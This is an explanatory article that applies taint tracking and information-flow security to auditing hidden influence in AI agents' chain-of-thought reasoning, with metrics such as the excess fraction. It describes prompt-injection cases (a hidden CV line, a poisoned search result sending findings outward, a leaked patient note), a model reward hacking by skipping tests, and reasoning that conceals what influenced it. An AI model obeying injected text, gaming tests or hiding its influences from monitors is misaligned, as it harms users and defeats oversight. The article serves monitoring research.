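# Taint Tracking as a Model for Auditing Hidden Influence in Agent Reasoning

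## What are taint tracking and chain-of-thought monitoring?

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that marks data from a chosen origin, such as a web form or a password file, and follows the mark through a program to the operations that the data affects. Chain-of-thought monitoring comes from AI safety. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor, usually another language model, reads that reasoning for signs of trouble. Security researchers have spent about fifty years working out what it means for one piece of data to influence another. People who oversee AI agents now face a version of the same problem, because a web page, an email or a remark in the prompt can change what an agent does, and the agent's written reasoning may not mention the influence.

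### Following data through a program

Suppose a website lets visitors look up a user by name. The program behind it might have three lines:

```
name  := read_web_form()
query := "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
run_on_database(query)
```

If a visitor types "Ada", the database returns Ada's record. But if the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a database command, the quotation mark ends the quoted name early and the database runs the command, which might delete the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

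In taint tracking, the web form is a source, an input whose influence someone wants to follow. The database call is a sink, an operation where that influence matters. The tracker puts a taint label on `name` when it arrives from the form. The next line builds `query` partly from `name`, so the tracker labels `query` too, which is called propagation. At the last line, the labelled data reaches the sink, and the tracker halts the program or raises a warning. It does this for "Ada" as well as for the attack, because the label records only where the data came from.

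*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley) defines these steps formally for a small programming language. A taint policy specifies which operations introduce labels, how labels pass from operands to results, and what the system checks as the program runs. Labels usually propagate by a logical "or", so a sum is tainted if either of its terms is. In the paper's worked example, a program reads a number, doubles it, adds 5 and jumps to the instruction at the resulting address. With an input of 20, the program computes 40 and then 45, both of which carry the label. The machine halts at the jump because an outsider who can choose the next instruction can take over the program.

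Such a tracker can label too much or too little. Over-tainting means labelling data that the source did not influence. For example, programs often clear a variable by combining it with itself in a way that always gives zero, and the "or" rule labels the zero. Under-tainting means missing a real influence. If a program uses the visitor's number to pick an entry from a table, the entry itself is clean, even though the visitor's input determined which one was picked. Labelling the entry as well would capture this influence, but it can cause false alarms. Schwartz and colleagues note that under this stricter rule, every non-trivial run of the network tool tcpdump would set off an alarm, because tcpdump uses the first byte of each packet to pick the right printing routine.

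### Secrets flowing out, untrusted data flowing in

Taint tracking is used to protect confidentiality and integrity, which *Prudent Design Principles for Information Flow Control* (Bastys, Piessens and Sabelfeld, 2018) defines by their sources and sinks. Confidentiality concerns information that passes from secret sources to public sinks, and integrity concerns information that passes from untrusted sources to trusted sinks. A password in a public log breaks confidentiality, while a visitor's text inside a database command breaks integrity.

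The same information-flow methods handle both confidentiality and integrity, with the direction reversed. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, trace this observation to earlier work by Biba, but add that a system can also damage integrity with no outside help, by computing something wrongly. Information-flow methods therefore cover only the part of integrity that Birgisson, Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Unifying Facets of Information Integrity*, describe as the independence of trusted output from untrusted input.

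Hidden influence, meaning influence on an agent's answer or action that its written reasoning does not give as a factor, is mainly a question of integrity rather than confidentiality. If text on a web page leads an agent to pay the wrong account, it has changed a decision without leaking a secret. Real attacks often involve both, since a planted instruction may cause an agent to send out a private file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between defences that block untrusted inputs from influencing the choice of tool calls and defences that keep sensitive data away from untrusted sinks. Hidden influence does not fit the first category exactly, because its source may be trustworthy. For example, a user's remark "I think the answer is B" is a legitimate input, but it can still sway an answer whose stated reasons never mention it.

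### Explicit and implicit flow

In the database example, the visitor's text spreads through copying. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) gives definitions that also cover influence without copying. Denning and Denning wanted a check that a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, could perform before the program runs.

In Denning and Denning's model, a flow policy consists of a set of security classes and a relation that states which classes may flow into which. Every variable and file belongs to a class. The simplest policy has the classes "nonconfidential" and "confidential" and forbids flows from confidential to nonconfidential. The military version extends this to levels from unclassified to top secret. Denning and Denning require the classes to form a lattice, so that any two classes have a unique lowest class into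 which both may flow. This saves work when the compiler checks `c := a + b`, because it can combine the classes of `a` and `b` into that one class and check only whether it may flow into the class of `c`. Integrity labels work the same way. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which applies the model to AI agents, uses the classes "trusted" and "untrusted", and whatever derives from both is untrusted.

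Information flows from *x* to *y*, on Denning and Denning's definition, whenever information stored in *x* is "transferred to, or used to derive information transferred to" *y*. The flow is explicit if the operations that produce it do not depend on the value of *x*. The assignment `y := x` is the plain case, because it copies whatever *x* happens to hold. The flow is implicit if a statement moves something else into *y*, and the value of *x* decides whether that statement runs. Their example, in which *x* is either 0 or 1, is a single line:

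```
y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0
```

| *x* at the start | *y* after the first statement | Does `y := 0` run? | *y* at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 |

Either way, *y* ends up equal to *x*, even though the program never assigns *x* to *y*. It assigns only the constants 1 and 0, which Denning and Denning place in the lowest class because an ordinary constant carries no information about any variable. A tracker that follows only copying therefore has nothing to label. The line transfers one bit, but a program that repeats it for every bit of a password reproduces the password.

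In the bottom row of the table, the assignment inside the `if` never happens, and an observer who sees *y* = 1 learns the value of *x* from its absence. Denning and Denning therefore treat the condition as a source for everything that its branch could change. The compiler accepts the line only if the class of *x* may flow into the class of *y*, whether or not the branch runs. They leave covert channels, such as a program's running time, to other mechanisms.

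### Reading the code and following a run

Denning and Denning's check is a static analysis of the program's text, including both branches of each conditional. It covers every possible run and adds no run-time overhead. It also rejects some harmless programs, because no general procedure can decide exactly which flows will occur, and the compiler must rely on the flows the text specifies. For example, the assignment in `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z` is unreachable, but the compiler still rejects the program if *z* is not allowed to flow into *y*.

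Dynamic tracking follows one execution as it happens, and it handles implicit flow poorly. Schwartz and colleagues give a program that reads *x*, sets *y* to 1 only if *x* is 1, and then sets *z* to 42 regardless. Only the assignment to *y* depends on *x*, but when *x* is 1 the program makes both assignments in sequence, and that run alone doesn't show which of them depends on *x*.

A dynamic system can do somewhat better by labelling whatever the program writes inside a branch that depends on a tainted condition. But as Sabelfeld and Myers explain, a run that skips the branch writes nothing there, so no check takes place, and the unchanged variable still reveals the secret. Keeping the label in force for the rest of the execution is safe, but labels then accumulate until most results carry one, a problem known as label creep. A static analysis can drop the label after the `if` statement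 because the next line runs whichever way the condition came out. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that confidentiality is a property of the whole set of possible executions. Noninterference, the requirement that changing a given input never changes a given output, is therefore defined by comparing runs.

An AI agent's log is a record of one run.

### What an agent does and what a monitor reads

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, which are programs that search the web, open files, run code or make payments. In each pass through the loop, the model reads its context, meaning the user's request and everything that has happened since, then writes reasoning and calls a tool. The tool's result is added to the context, and the loop repeats. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*,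 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues show an agent repairing a small codebase by alternating between reasoning, viewing files and editing them.

The agent loop has recognisable sources and sinks when seen from outside. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which adapts taint tracking to agents, lists web-search tools as sources, and tools that run code or write files as sinks. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says the aim is to keep untrusted data from having unauthorised influence over privileged tool calls, memory updates and other actions that change something. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the system checks each tool call before it runs by comparing the labels on the context and on the call's arguments with a policy.

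The model in the middle of the loop is harder to deal with. Databases can prevent injection with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately so that the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent, because instructions and data reach the model as one stream and it only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model can treat that line as an instruction.

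A tracker must therefore assume that any output may depend on anything in the context, and it has no `if` statement to inspect. The "or" rule still applies, but under it a single untrusted web page taints every later step. The resulting label is correct as a warning that the page could have influenced a payment, but it can't be used to determine whether the page did.

The chain of thought is the text that a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce it at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect this text to be informative. The model needs it as working memory on hard enough tasks, and it may tend to think out loud even on easier ones. The paper describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the chain of thought, together with other relevant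 information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or have someone look more closely. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents such monitoring as one layer of defence alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review.

A monitor can easily detect manipulation when the agent writes down what influenced it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a manipulated agent might write "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which names the source (the website), the sink (the transfer) and the connection between them. They also warn that chains of thought are incomplete records of the reasoning behind an action.

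A monitor receives a transcript and an instruction about what to look for, and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. Baker and colleagues measured how much access to the chain of thought helps. They monitored an OpenAI reasoning model during training on coding tasks, where it had learned two ways to pass without doing the work: quitting before all the tests had run, and raising an error that made the testing framework skip them. They used the language model GPT-4o as the monitor, with the same prompt in two setups. In one it received only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and in the other it also received the chain of thought. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating with the chain of thought and 60% without it. The gap was widest for early exits, where it caught 93% with the chain of thought and 40% without. Precision, roughly the share of flags that were correct, was slightly lower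 with the chain of thought, at 77% compared with 81% without. The researchers could score the monitors only because a plain text search finds both tricks in hindsight, so the figures may not carry over to subtler cheating.

Those monitors were used to detect misconduct, which usually leaves something odd to notice, but hidden influence may not. Suppose an agent booking a hotel reads a review site that heavily praises one hotel, books that hotel, and writes that it is the closest to the station. That may be true, but the agent might have chosen a different hotel if it had never opened the site. A monitor with only this transcript would find nothing wrong, because the reason and the booking are both sensible. A taint tracker would show that data from an untrusted page reached the payment, but it would show the same for almost any booking made after a web search. An auditor can't learn from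 either tool alone which inputs influenced the booking and whether the agent's text discloses that influence.

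## What do explicit and implicit flow mean in a chain of thought?

Suppose a user asks a purchasing agent to order 40 toner cartridges from supplier A or B, whichever offers the better deal. To check delivery times, the agent opens an untrusted web forum, where someone has written that "everyone here uses B". The agent orders from B. If the page had been identical except for that remark, the agent would have ordered from A, which is slightly cheaper, so the remark influenced the order. How much of this shows up in the agent's log depends on how the influence travelled and on what the agent wrote about it.

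### Copying the remark and acting on it

Explicit flow in a program is a direct transfer, such as `y := x`. The closest thing in an agent is copying or rewording text from the page. The remark flows explicitly into the chain of thought if the agent writes "B is the standard choice here". It can also flow explicitly into the tool call:

```
place_order(supplier="B", item="toner", quantity=40,
            note="Standard supplier at this office")
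```

The `note` argument carries the content of the remark in other words. Without the note, the order looks like this:

```
place_order(supplier="B", item="toner", quantity=40)
```

The letter B occurs in both the remark and the order, but the user's request contained it too, so the agent did not need the page to get it. The remark only settled which of two available names went into the field. This is implicit flow, and it has the same structure as Denning and Denning's one-line example, where `y` ends up equal to `x` although the program only ever assigns constants:

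```
choice := "A"
if page_favours_B then choice := "B"
place_order(choice)
```

The comparison also covers the branch that does not run. If the page had no remark and the agent ordered from A, the order would still depend on the page, because a different page would have led to a different order. A tracker that searches the order for text from the page would find nothing in either case.

One path can include both kinds of flow. Denning and Denning treat flow as transitive, so information that flows from *x* to *y* and from *y* to *z* also flows from *x* to *z*. Suppose the agent writes "everyone here uses B, so I'll go with B" and then sends the order without a note. The remark flows explicitly into the chain of thought, which then determines the supplier field. The flow from page to order is implicit, but anyone who reads the reasoning can see it, so implicit flow is not the same as hidden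 influence. Influence can also be hidden when the flow is explicit, for example if the order includes the note about the standard supplier but the reasoning justifies B only by its delivery time.

### Whether the reasoning gives the remark as a factor

Influence is articulated if the chain of thought states it as a factor in the decision. Ordinary programs have little that corresponds to this, because a variable holds a value without recording why. The nearest equivalent is a log message, but a program can print "chose B on price" after testing a different condition. Whether an influence is articulated therefore needs to be classified separately from whether its flow is explicit or implicit.

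Some researchers set a fairly strict standard for articulating an influence. In the experiments of *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), prompts contain cues such as a professor's suggested answer, and a second language model judges whether the response articulates the cue's influence. The judge is instructed to pass a response only if a reader can easily see that the cue caused the final answer, so a response that only says "the professor suggested B" fails. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses nearly the same instructions, and there a response passes if it calls the professor's suggestion important supporting evidence. By this standard, "since everyone here uses B, I'll choose B" articulates an influence, but "the forum says everyone uses B" does not. The second paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without putting a hint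 into words.

Influence and articulation can combine in four ways. In the last two rows of the table, B is the cheaper supplier, and the agent would have chosen it without the remark.

| Did the remark change the order? | Does the reasoning give it as a factor? | What the agent might write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "The prices are close and everyone here uses B, so B." | Articulated influence |
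| Yes | No | "B has a good delivery record, so B." | Hidden influence |
| No | Yes | "Everyone here uses B, so B." | A stated influence that did not occur |
| No | No | "B is cheaper, so B." | No influence, and none stated |

An agent can also mention a remark in its reasoning without saying whether the remark affected its choice. It might write "The forum mentions that everyone uses B. Comparing total cost, B comes out ahead." If the agent would have chosen B anyway, it has repeated the remark but not used it, and the case belongs in the last row. But the agent could write much the same text when the remark did change its choice, and then the influence is hidden even though the remark is visible.

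*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) shows this happening in an excerpt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to choose a software library. The user has passed on a complaint about how one library's maintainers treat contributors, and a system prompt tells the model to acknowledge such context briefly and then decide on technical grounds. The model's reasoning does that, but the model still switches away from the library it would otherwise have used. A monitor that searches for the complaint would find it, but could easily believe the model's dismissal of it.

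Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, set out the same four combinations with a weaker second axis. They insert a word or phrase into a question and record whether the model's decision changes (influence, *I* = 1 or 0) and whether its explanation mentions the insertion (mention, *M* = 1 or 0). In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must say why. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if inserting "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", and leave it out if the answer stays the same.

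Cheah and colleagues note that some earlier tests consider only the influential cases. A model could do well on such a test by mentioning everything in the prompt. Measuring the correlation between *I* and *M* over a balanced dataset prevents this, because the correlation is zero for a model that always or never mentions the insertion. But *M* counts any citation, so a remark that the agent repeats without using counts as an error. It would not be an error under the stricter articulation standard, because the agent has claimed nothing about the remark's effect.

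Both axes also come in degrees. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives an example in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the word "grayish" moves the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment", but its explanation never mentions the word. Most insertions presumably have much smaller effects. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore correlates whether the explanation mentions the inserted word with how much the model's probabilities shift, which captures influences too weak to change the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) comes closer to measuring articulation, the other axis, because it compares the causal effect of each concept in a question with how often the model's explanations present that concept as a cause.

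### How current definitions sort the two orders

*Ghost in the Agent*, which presents an auditing system named NeuroTaint, defines flow from a source, such as a web search, to a later tool call. Explicit content propagation means that the call's arguments contain part of the source's content or let a reader recover its meaning. Implicit control influence means that the source affects whether the agent makes a call, or which call it makes, but none of the source's content appears in the arguments. The test is to replace the source with neutral text and see whether the call disappears or its arguments change. The order with the note is explicit, and the bare order for B is implicit.

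The bare order, however, fits the formula but not the verbal definition. The agent uses `place_order` for either supplier, so the remark changes only an argument, not whether the agent calls a tool or which tool it calls. The formula seems the better guide, because many decisions that matter (a supplier, a rating, a recipient) are arguments to a tool that the agent would have called anyway.

Requiring the content to be absent also departs from the classical definition. In Denning and Denning's example, the flow is implicit because of how the value reaches `y`, even though an observer can recover the whole value from `y`.

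Explicit and implicit flow are hard to separate in practice. The main example of implicit influence in *Ghost in the Agent* is a poisoned search result containing instructions to submit the agent's findings to an outside address through a particular tool. The agent complies, and the paper describes such attacks as leaving no data footprint in the call. But the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the call, which is explicit propagation by the paper's definition. The search result both supplied an argument and determined which tool the agent used.

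*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tool that estimates which parts of a prompt an output uses, does not separate explicit from implicit flow. Under its definition, an input "reaches" an output if the output visibly reflects it. The output may copy or transform the input's content, or the content may determine a decision, a selection, a computed value, the format or a quantity. Both toner orders meet this definition, which is sensible for a tracker because the taint label should follow the remark in either case.

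The notion of reach comes from earlier work with the same lead author. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, argue that what a model does with an input lies on a spectrum, and they divide it into five levels. Applied to the supplier remark, the levels look like this:

| Level | What survives | In the toner order |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preservation | The wording | `note="everyone here uses B"` |
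| Semantic preservation | The meaning, in new words | `note="Standard supplier at this office"` |
| Compression | The main points of a longer text | A one-line summary of the forum thread |
| Signal extraction | A decision, score or category | `supplier="B"` and no note |
| Blocked or absent | Nothing | `supplier="B"` and no note, if B would have won anyway |

The first three levels correspond roughly to explicit flow, and signal extraction corresponds roughly to implicit flow. The two kinds of flow often occur together. Xu and colleagues collected 8,119 input-output pairs, using prompts from real Python applications and values reconstructed from the code. They sorted the pairs with a finer scheme of 25 labels, and 76.3% of the inputs received more than one. For instance, an output may echo a keyword from an input and also follow the direction the input sets.

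The last two rows of the table contain the same order, so no one can tell them apart by reading it. This limits any definition that relies on what the output visibly reflects. Xu and colleagues had three language models label each prompt and output by reading them. The models agreed well (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but agreement doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. The errors that the researchers report include a system prompt that the models marked "Ignored" although it had shaped the style of the output. When the output is only an order for B, a labeller can see that the remark favours B and that the agent chose B, but not whether the price alone would have led to the same choice.

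Replacing the remark and running the agent again answers that question more directly, but it can also miss influence. If two forum pages both contain the remark, removing either one may leave the order unchanged, because the other is enough. Each page would then appear to have no influence, although the agent would have ordered from A if both were removed. Xu, Li and colleagues prove a general version of this and connect it to the familiar failure of "but for" tests when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

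### "Explicit" and "implicit" as descriptions of the prompt

Duzan and Cooper Stickland use "explicit" and "implicit" to describe how an influence enters the prompt, whereas taint tracking uses them to describe how it gets from the source to the action. In their explicit-influence settings, the prompt directly pressures the model to hide something, for example by telling it to act on a detail and conceal having done so. In their implicit-influence settings, the prompt simply includes the detail, often as a casual aside. One such aside, that a product is trending on Reddit, is similar to the supplier remark.

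An influence can be implicit in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's sense while the flow is explicit, and vice versa. If the agent rewords the casual forum remark in the order's note, the influence is implicit but the flow is explicit. If the user instead writes "choose whichever supplier is more popular, and don't say that's why", the influence is explicit, but the bare order that follows shows only an implicit flow from that instruction.

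*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) also sorts preference cues into "implicit" and "explicit" ones, and the labels again describe the cue. Neither paper's detection rate for implicit influence therefore measures how often implicit flow is detected.

### Where a model is unlike a program

For Denning and Denning, a plain assignment is an explicit flow because it copies a value regardless of what the value is. A language model summarising a forum page chooses what to copy based partly on what the page says. It keeps "everyone here uses B" because the sentence bears on the purchase, and it leaves out the cookie notice. By the strict definition, then, almost every transfer through a model has an implicit part. *Ghost in the Agent* uses a looser test, whether the content can be recovered at the destination, which is easier to apply to text.

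Even that test is harder to carry out than in a program, where the remark would sit in a named variable and the tracker would pass its label along with each operation. An agent's context can carry a label on the forum page, but the sentences the model then writes have no pointer back to the words they came from. "B is the standard choice here" shares only two words with "everyone here uses B". In one test case from *Ghost in the Agent*, a web page contains hidden instructions to put a confidential patient note into the agent's research memo, rewritten in "polished analyst language". The agent does so, and no exact string from the hidden text survives for a tracker to match. Matching by meaning can recover such cases, but it may also point to the wrong source. If the user has written in their notes that staff like B, a sentence in the reasoning about B's popularity could come from the notes,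 the forum or both.

Branches are harder still, because a model's equivalent of an `if` happens inside its numerical weights. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) adds that any token may weakly affect any later one, so noninterference is too strong a target for agents built on language models. An auditor therefore needs to know how much influence each input had, not just whether it could have had any.

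The branch stays hidden even when we look inside the model. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that an attention component can give an input almost no weight in a recorded run even though a different value of that input would have flipped the output. They compare this to implicit flow through a branch not taken. Such cases may be rare, since none of the 11,746 true flows in their data for one model had such a low attention reading.

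A chain of thought can contain sentences that look like branches. The agent might write "If the prices are within 5%, I'll choose the supplier that more people use", then note a gap of 3% and order from B, the more widely used supplier. In a program, the machine runs the `if` line, so the line is reliable evidence of what decided the outcome. The agent's sentence may have guided the order, or the model may have written it to fit a choice it had already made. An auditor can test this by changing the price gap to 10% and running the agent again. If the agent still orders from B, the rule it wrote did not decide the purchase.

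## What exactly must a monitor detect?

Changing the price gap and running the agent again lets us compare two runs. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer used such comparisons to define noninterference, a formal security requirement. *Noninterference*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides on their paper, lists four stages in defining security: determine what a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the system meets the requirement. For hidden influence, the need is already clear, but turning it into a testable requirement takes more work, partly because Goguen and Meseguer assumed a machine that always responds to the same input in the same way.

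### Why one log is not enough

Goguen and Meseguer were concerned with secrecy. When users with high and low clearances share a machine, noninterference requires that deleting every command from the high users would change nothing the low users see. The toner order needs the same test for integrity. Here the forum remark corresponds to the high users' commands, and the order to what the low users see. If the agent satisfies noninterference, deleting the remark never changes the order.

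*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why nobody can check this requirement by reading a single log. Many policies divide traces, the records of individual runs, into allowed and forbidden ones. For example, a policy may forbid a system from writing to the network after reading from a file, and one log that contains a file read followed by a network write is enough to show a violation. Under noninterference, a trace is acceptable only if the system would also produce a second trace, without the high users' commands but with the same events for the low users. Clarkson and Schneider call such a policy a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, and each set of traces represents a system that the policy allows. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow response doesn't by itself break it.

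Chain-of-thought monitors must handle both kinds of policy. The cheating that Baker and colleagues monitored leaves evidence in the log of a single run, but hidden influence doesn't. If the agent orders from B and gives delivery times as its reason, the log reads the same whether or not the remark changed the agent's choice.

Dynamic taint trackers have the same limitation, even when they label more than copied data. Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment*, give a short program that defeats a tracker which also labels anything written inside a branch with a tainted condition. The tainted input is `y`, which is either 0 or 1:

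```
1. x := 0; z := 0
2. if y = 1 then x := 1 else z := 1
3. if x = 0 then w := 0
4. if z = 0 then w := 1
```

| `y` | After line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 | `w` at the end | Label on `w` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x` = 1 (labelled), `z` = 0 (clean) | skipped | `w := 1` | 1 | none |
| 0 | `x` = 0 (clean), `z` = 1 (labelled) | `w := 0` | skipped | 0 | none |

In each run, the variable that triggers the assignment to `w` is clean only because the program skipped the branch that would have changed it. A tracker that follows only the executed lines therefore never labels `w`, although `w` always equals `y`. Labelling everything the program writes after it reads tainted data would catch the flow but cause label creep. Comparing the two rows reveals the flow, because `w` changes when `y` does.

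Clarkson and Schneider describe an observer who can compare runs of a system without access to its code. The observer watches a run, resets the system, runs it again, and collects the traces. If the program is deterministic, two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret but whose public outputs differ prove a violation. No number of matching pairs proves that the program is safe, because another secret might change the public output. An auditor can also reset an agent and run it again, but a language model's output varies even when the prompt is unchanged.

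### From a changed order to a changed probability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The toner agent might order from A in one run and from B in the next after reading the same page. So if it orders from B in one run with the remark and from A in one run without it, the difference could be a coincidence.

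One way to allow for randomness is to require only that the set of possible outputs stays the same when the secret changes. Clarkson and Schneider's paper describes a system that meets this requirement but can still leak a secret. The system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and how it chooses among the three is unspecified. It passes because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. But if it picks each option equally often, it prints 1 in two thirds of runs when the secret is 1 and in one third when the secret is 0. Anyone who can run it many times will learn the secret. The forum remark works in much the same way, since both suppliers remain possible and only their frequencies change.

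Probabilistic noninterference closes this gap by requiring every visible behaviour to have the same probability whatever the secret is. Štorek and colleagues explain why this is too strict to be useful for a language model: even the forum's cookie notice could slightly change the probability of an order from B. Almost every agent that reads web pages would fail, whether the page had decided the purchase or barely affected it. A usable specification has to measure how much the probability changes.

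Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that auditors cannot avoid probabilities by removing the randomness when they test an individual response. To remove it, an auditor could set the model to choose the most likely token every time, or reuse the same random seed, and then check whether deleting the remark flips the answer. But deleting a sentence slightly changes the token probabilities throughout the response. At some point the model may write a different word, and the two texts diverge from there. The final answer can then flip even if the model treated the deleted sentence as irrelevant.

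If the agent were evenly split between A and B, and deleting the page's footer only reshuffled its random choices, about half of the orders for B would switch to A, and about as many would switch from A to B. Testing single responses would make it seem that the footer had decided half of the purchases, although the agent chooses B equally often with and without it.

Bürger and colleagues point out that two seeds can produce word-for-word identical reasoning when the remark is present, yet only one of the two answers may flip when the remark is deleted. The flip test would then label one response as influenced and the other as not. No monitor could get both right from the text alone, because the texts are the same. Bürger and colleagues therefore measure influence over many responses and make no claims about individual ones.

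### Counting the excess orders

Bürger and colleagues use a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues, which they rederive with its assumptions stated explicitly. They write p11 for the probability of a chosen target answer when the input is present, and p01 for the probability when it is absent. The second digit is 1 in both because the model writes a chain of thought before answering in both conditions. In the toner example, the input is the forum remark and the target answer is an order from B.

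Suppose an auditor runs the agent 1,000 times with the remark and 1,000 times without it. The agent orders from B in 600 of the first set and 450 of the second, so p11 = 0.60 and p01 = 0.45. The total effect is p11 − p01, or 0.15, so the remark raises the chance of an order from B by 15 percentage points.

The auditor also wants to know how many of the 600 orders involved the remark. Without it, considerations such as price, delivery times and chance produced 450 orders for B. Bürger and colleagues assume that these other considerations would produce at most the same number when the remark is present. At least 150 of the 600 orders must then have needed the remark. Dividing the total effect by p11 gives this share, which is called the excess fraction:

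```
R = max(0, p11 − p01) / p11
  = (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60
  = 0.25
```

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how much of the disease among exposed people exceeds the rate among unexposed people. R is zero if the remark makes the target answer less likely, because R measures only influence towards that answer.

The excess fraction is a minimum, and the true share could be much larger. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that always reaches the correct diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value, and reaches it half the time without that value. R is then 0.5. The model may have used the value in only half the cases and relied on other evidence in the rest. Or it may have used the value in every case, even though other evidence would have been enough half the time. Both possibilities produce the same results, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Similarly,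 the toner agent may have relied on the remark in all 600 orders.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the remark makes the agent favor B in some runs and distrust it in others, the total effect may be zero even though the remark mattered in many runs. A test that deletes the remark also understates its influence if another page repeats it.

### Comparing influence with disclosure

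The other half of the specification is the articulation rate, the share of target answers whose chain of thought describes the input's influence. Bürger and colleagues have a language model read each chain of thought and label the input "not mentioned", "mentioned" or "influential". Only the "influential" label counts toward the rate, so merely restating the input is not enough.

If at least a quarter of the orders for B depended on the remark, we can expect at least a quarter of the chains of thought to give it as a factor only under a further assumption. A chain of thought can't record every influence on an answer, since that would mean writing out the model's entire computation, so Bürger and colleagues require it to state only the key factors. They then assume that an input is a key factor if it systematically pushed the model towards the target answer and its total effect is "not vanishingly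 small".

This gives a testable requirement: among runs where the input is present and the agent gives the target answer, the articulation rate must be at least R. The score measures how close a model comes:

```
M0 = min(1, articulation rate / R)
```

Suppose the toner agent cites the remark as a factor in its reasoning for 5% of its orders from B. Then M0 = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20. Out of every 100 orders from B, at least 25 depended on the remark, but the agent cited it in only 5. The influence was therefore hidden in at least 20 orders. The test can't identify which ones, and an auditor can't determine whether the remark influenced a particular order by rereading the log.

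The assumption about key factors is the weakest part of this argument, as Bürger and colleagues acknowledge. An input can have a consistent effect simply by tipping close calls. In the toner purchase, for example, A is only slightly cheaper, and an agent that explains its choice by price and delivery may have given its main reasons correctly. But a person who plants the remark to win business gains 15 percentage points whether or not the remark counts as "key". If the purpose is to catch that person, a tie-breaker seems well worth disclosing, though which influences an agent may accept is a separate policy question.

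Bürger and colleagues score an input only if its measured total effect is above 8 percentage points, partly to exclude trivial tie-breakers. The threshold also protects against noise, since R is the denominator of the score and a small error in a small R changes the score a lot. The standard error of the toner agent's 15-point effect is about 2 points with 1,000 runs in each condition, but about 13 points with 30 runs, when the effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new language model, uses 30 responses per condition, so its results are more reliable as averages over many questions than for any single question.

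Both papers also choose cases using one set of responses and score them using another. Some inputs pass a threshold only by chance, and reusing the same responses to score them would exaggerate their effect, making R too high and the score too low.

### What a high score can conceal

A low M0 is strong evidence of hidden influence if the assumptions hold, but a high M0 is much weaker evidence of disclosure, because the score compares two totals that may come from different orders. The toner agent could cite the remark as a reason for 25 orders it would have placed with B anyway, fail to cite it for the 25 that depended on it, and still score 1.

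Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out how much this matters. They consider the answers that would not have occurred without the input, and ask in what share of them a monitor detects the influence. They prove that M0 is only the upper limit of this detection rate, and they derive a lower limit:

```
max(0, (articulation rate + R − 1) / R)
```

The reasoning behind the lower limit is easy to follow with 100 orders from B. Suppose that 25 of them depended on the remark and the monitor flags 80. At most 75 flags can fall on the other orders, so at least 5 must fall on the 25 that matter, which is a detection rate of 20%. With R fixed at 0.25, the limits are as follows:

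| Orders flagged, out of 100 | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible detection rate (M0) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 20% |
| 25 | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 20% | 100% |
| 95 | 80% | 100% |

The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small model to explain the role of inputs more clearly, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points using the lower one. According to their paper, Guan and two colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026. The two limits are equal when the target answer never occurs without the input, because R is then 1 and every target answer depends on the input. Test designers can therefore get much more precise results by choosing target answers that the model would almost never give without the input.

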